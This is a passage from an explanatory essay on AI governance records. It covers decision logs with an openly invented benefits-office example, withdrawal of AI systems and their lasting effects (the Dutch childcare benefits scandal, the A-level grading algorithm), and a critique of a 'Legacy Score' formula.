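| Purpose | Intended uses of the model | Purpose of the whole system, with its context |
| Reasons for choices | Usually few | Key choices, assumptions and trade-offs |
| Known faults | Those known at release | Limitations and foreseeable harms, with later changes to the system |
| Dependants | None, because the maker rarely knows them | Connections to other systems, but not everyone who uses the results |
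| Tests | Results, often without the test cases | Methods, signed reports and a description of the data |
| Conditions for shutdown | Usually none | None required |

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers also record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. But a developer cannot explain a threshold that a customer chose, or list the spreadsheets that the customer's staff copy the results into. The customer has to keep that part of the record.

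The benefits office that investigates every claim scoring above 0.8 could have kept a record like this one, in which every detail is invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose claims for a fraud check by staff. The score alone must never stop a payment. |
| Reasons for choices | In March 2027 we chose 0.8 because it selected about 300 claims a week, which was all that 12 investigators could check. The head of benefits accepted four false alarms for each real fraud. We rejected postcode as an input because it closely tracked ethnicity. |
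| Known faults | Scores are too high for seasonal workers. An investigator must check their yearly income first. |
| Dependants | The payments team delays claims above 0.8. Since 2029 the debt team has also used the score to decide whom to phone. |
| Tests | 2,000 past claims with agreed answers, including 150 from seasonal workers. Run them all after any change to the model or prompt. |
| Conditions for shutdown | Stop if more than nine in ten selected claims prove honest for two quarters running, or if fewer than two employees can explain the system. Return to random checks. The head of benefits decides. |

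A successor who reads this in 2047 will know that 0.8 reflected the number of investigators and had no special connection with fraud. If the office then has 24 investigators, or a new model whose scores run higher, they can choose a new threshold on the same basis. They will also know to warn the debt team. The original designers could not have listed that team because it began using the score two years later, so someone has to update the record whenever another team starts to rely on the system.

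### What remains after shutdown

A record of dependants also matters after a system stops, because the system's past decisions remain in force. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title phrase for the lasting effects of a withdrawn system on the organisation that used it, and distinguishes six kinds: damaged public trust, responsibility that nobody has accepted, skills that staff have lost, wrong labels in the records, routines that still assume the system exists, and harm that nobody has put right.

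Wrong labels can be especially hard to notice. Suppose the benefits office withdraws its model but leaves the fraud warnings in claimants' files. A new model later trained on those files may repeat the old one's mistakes.

Frimpong's better-documented case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used a self-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Reports that year showed fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The harm outlasted the model, but the model was not its only cause, since the authority also decided how harshly to pursue the families it accused.

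The other case is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". It might have influenced how recruiters judged applicants even after Amazon abandoned it, but Frimpong admits this is an inference, because no public account describes what happened then.

Ehsan and colleagues gathered direct evidence of a similar effect in *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022). When Covid-19 prevented A-level exams in 2020, exam boards asked teachers to predict their students' grades and used an algorithm to adjust the predictions. After protests, the boards dropped the algorithm and relied on the teachers' predictions. But teachers had prepared those predictions as inputs for the algorithm, so dropping it did not give students the kind of grade they would have earned in an exam. The researchers spent more than a year on the case and conducted 47 interviews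 in Bangladesh, where students take these British qualifications. The interviews can show how the effects continued in people's lives, but not how common each effect was.

Frimpong proposes a 13-step procedure for withdrawing a system. An organisation would preserve the system's decisions, look for wrong data and surviving routines, test whether staff can still do the work, keep appeals open and name a person responsible for what remains. Nobody appears to have tried the full procedure. Its individual steps are sensible. Preserving the decisions is urgent because they may be unrecoverable later.

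Frimpong recognises that an organisation would be collecting evidence that others could use against it. Those with little to hide would be the most willing to take part. Frimpong therefore wants regulators or large customers to require the procedure, with some legal protection for honest reports, as in aviation. That protection would have to be narrow, because people harmed by a system need the same evidence to claim compensation.

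### Measuring whether good decisions survive staff turnover

Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes a way to measure whether an organisation can keep making sound decisions after the people who designed its system have left. Sarker calls this capacity "legacy", so here the word describes something desirable. The Legacy Score is:

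L = (K × G × H × A × F × J)^(1/6) × (1 − P)

The six letters in brackets stand for knowledge retention, governance, human oversight, adaptability, learning from feedback, and use of the correct local law. P is unresolved risk, such as undocumented exceptions or technical debt. Each value runs from 0 to 1. With values of 0.80, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.95, and P at 0.10, the score is about 0.74.

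The formula multiplies the six values, so a zero in any of them makes the score zero. An ordinary average would hide such a failure. If human oversight were zero, the other five values were 0.9 and P were 0.1, a score based on the average would still be 0.675.

But the score falls only slightly in response to anything short of collapse. If the organisation in the first example lost half of its knowledge about its system, cutting knowledge retention from 0.80 to 0.40, its score would drop only from 0.74 to 0.66, which is still respectable.

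Sarker has tested the framework only on synthetic data. The largest test simulated 10,000 decisions 200 times and compared two rules for choosing which decisions to automate. Sarker's rule led to about 29% fewer errors than a rule based only on the model's confidence. But the simulation made errors depend partly on factors that only Sarker's rule considered, so its advantage was built into the test. The test also did not simulate staff leaving, so it is unknown whether the Legacy Score predicts how organisations cope with turnover.

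One of Sarker's suggested measurements, how long staff need to reconstruct an earlier decision, would be useful even without the formula. Each year, a benefits office could pick ten decisions from three years earlier and ask employees who did not make them to explain each one. If the work takes an hour one year and a week the next, the office has learned more than it would from a change in a combined score.

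### Paperwork and understanding

An organisation can have complete paperwork and still not understand its system, which is the strongest objection to all these records. Naur's second team had full documentation of the compiler and still nearly ruined its design. Frimpong calls the modern version "paper compliance", in which an organisation has the required documents but lacks the people and authority to act on them. AI makes this easier, since a language model can write hundreds of plausible pages in an afternoon. Long documentation is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that anyone has thought carefully about the system.

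Documents cannot replace people who understand a system, but a good record helps those people learn faster. Some facts are also lost if nobody writes them down. Even a skilled successor could not work out from the number 0.8 that the office once had 12 investigators.

Regulators can ask for a demonstration as well as a document. They could ask an employee who did not write the record to use it to carry out the shutdown procedure on a test copy. This would resemble the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed. The EU's financial rules already require firms to test their exit plans. A firm can still arrange an easy test, but faking a working handover is harder than filling in a form.

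In these texts, the rules written specifically for AI cover entry into service in more detail than exit. An organisation that follows only those rules could have a thorough record of how its system began but no plan for ending it. It should therefore write the shutdown conditions and handover plan before launch.
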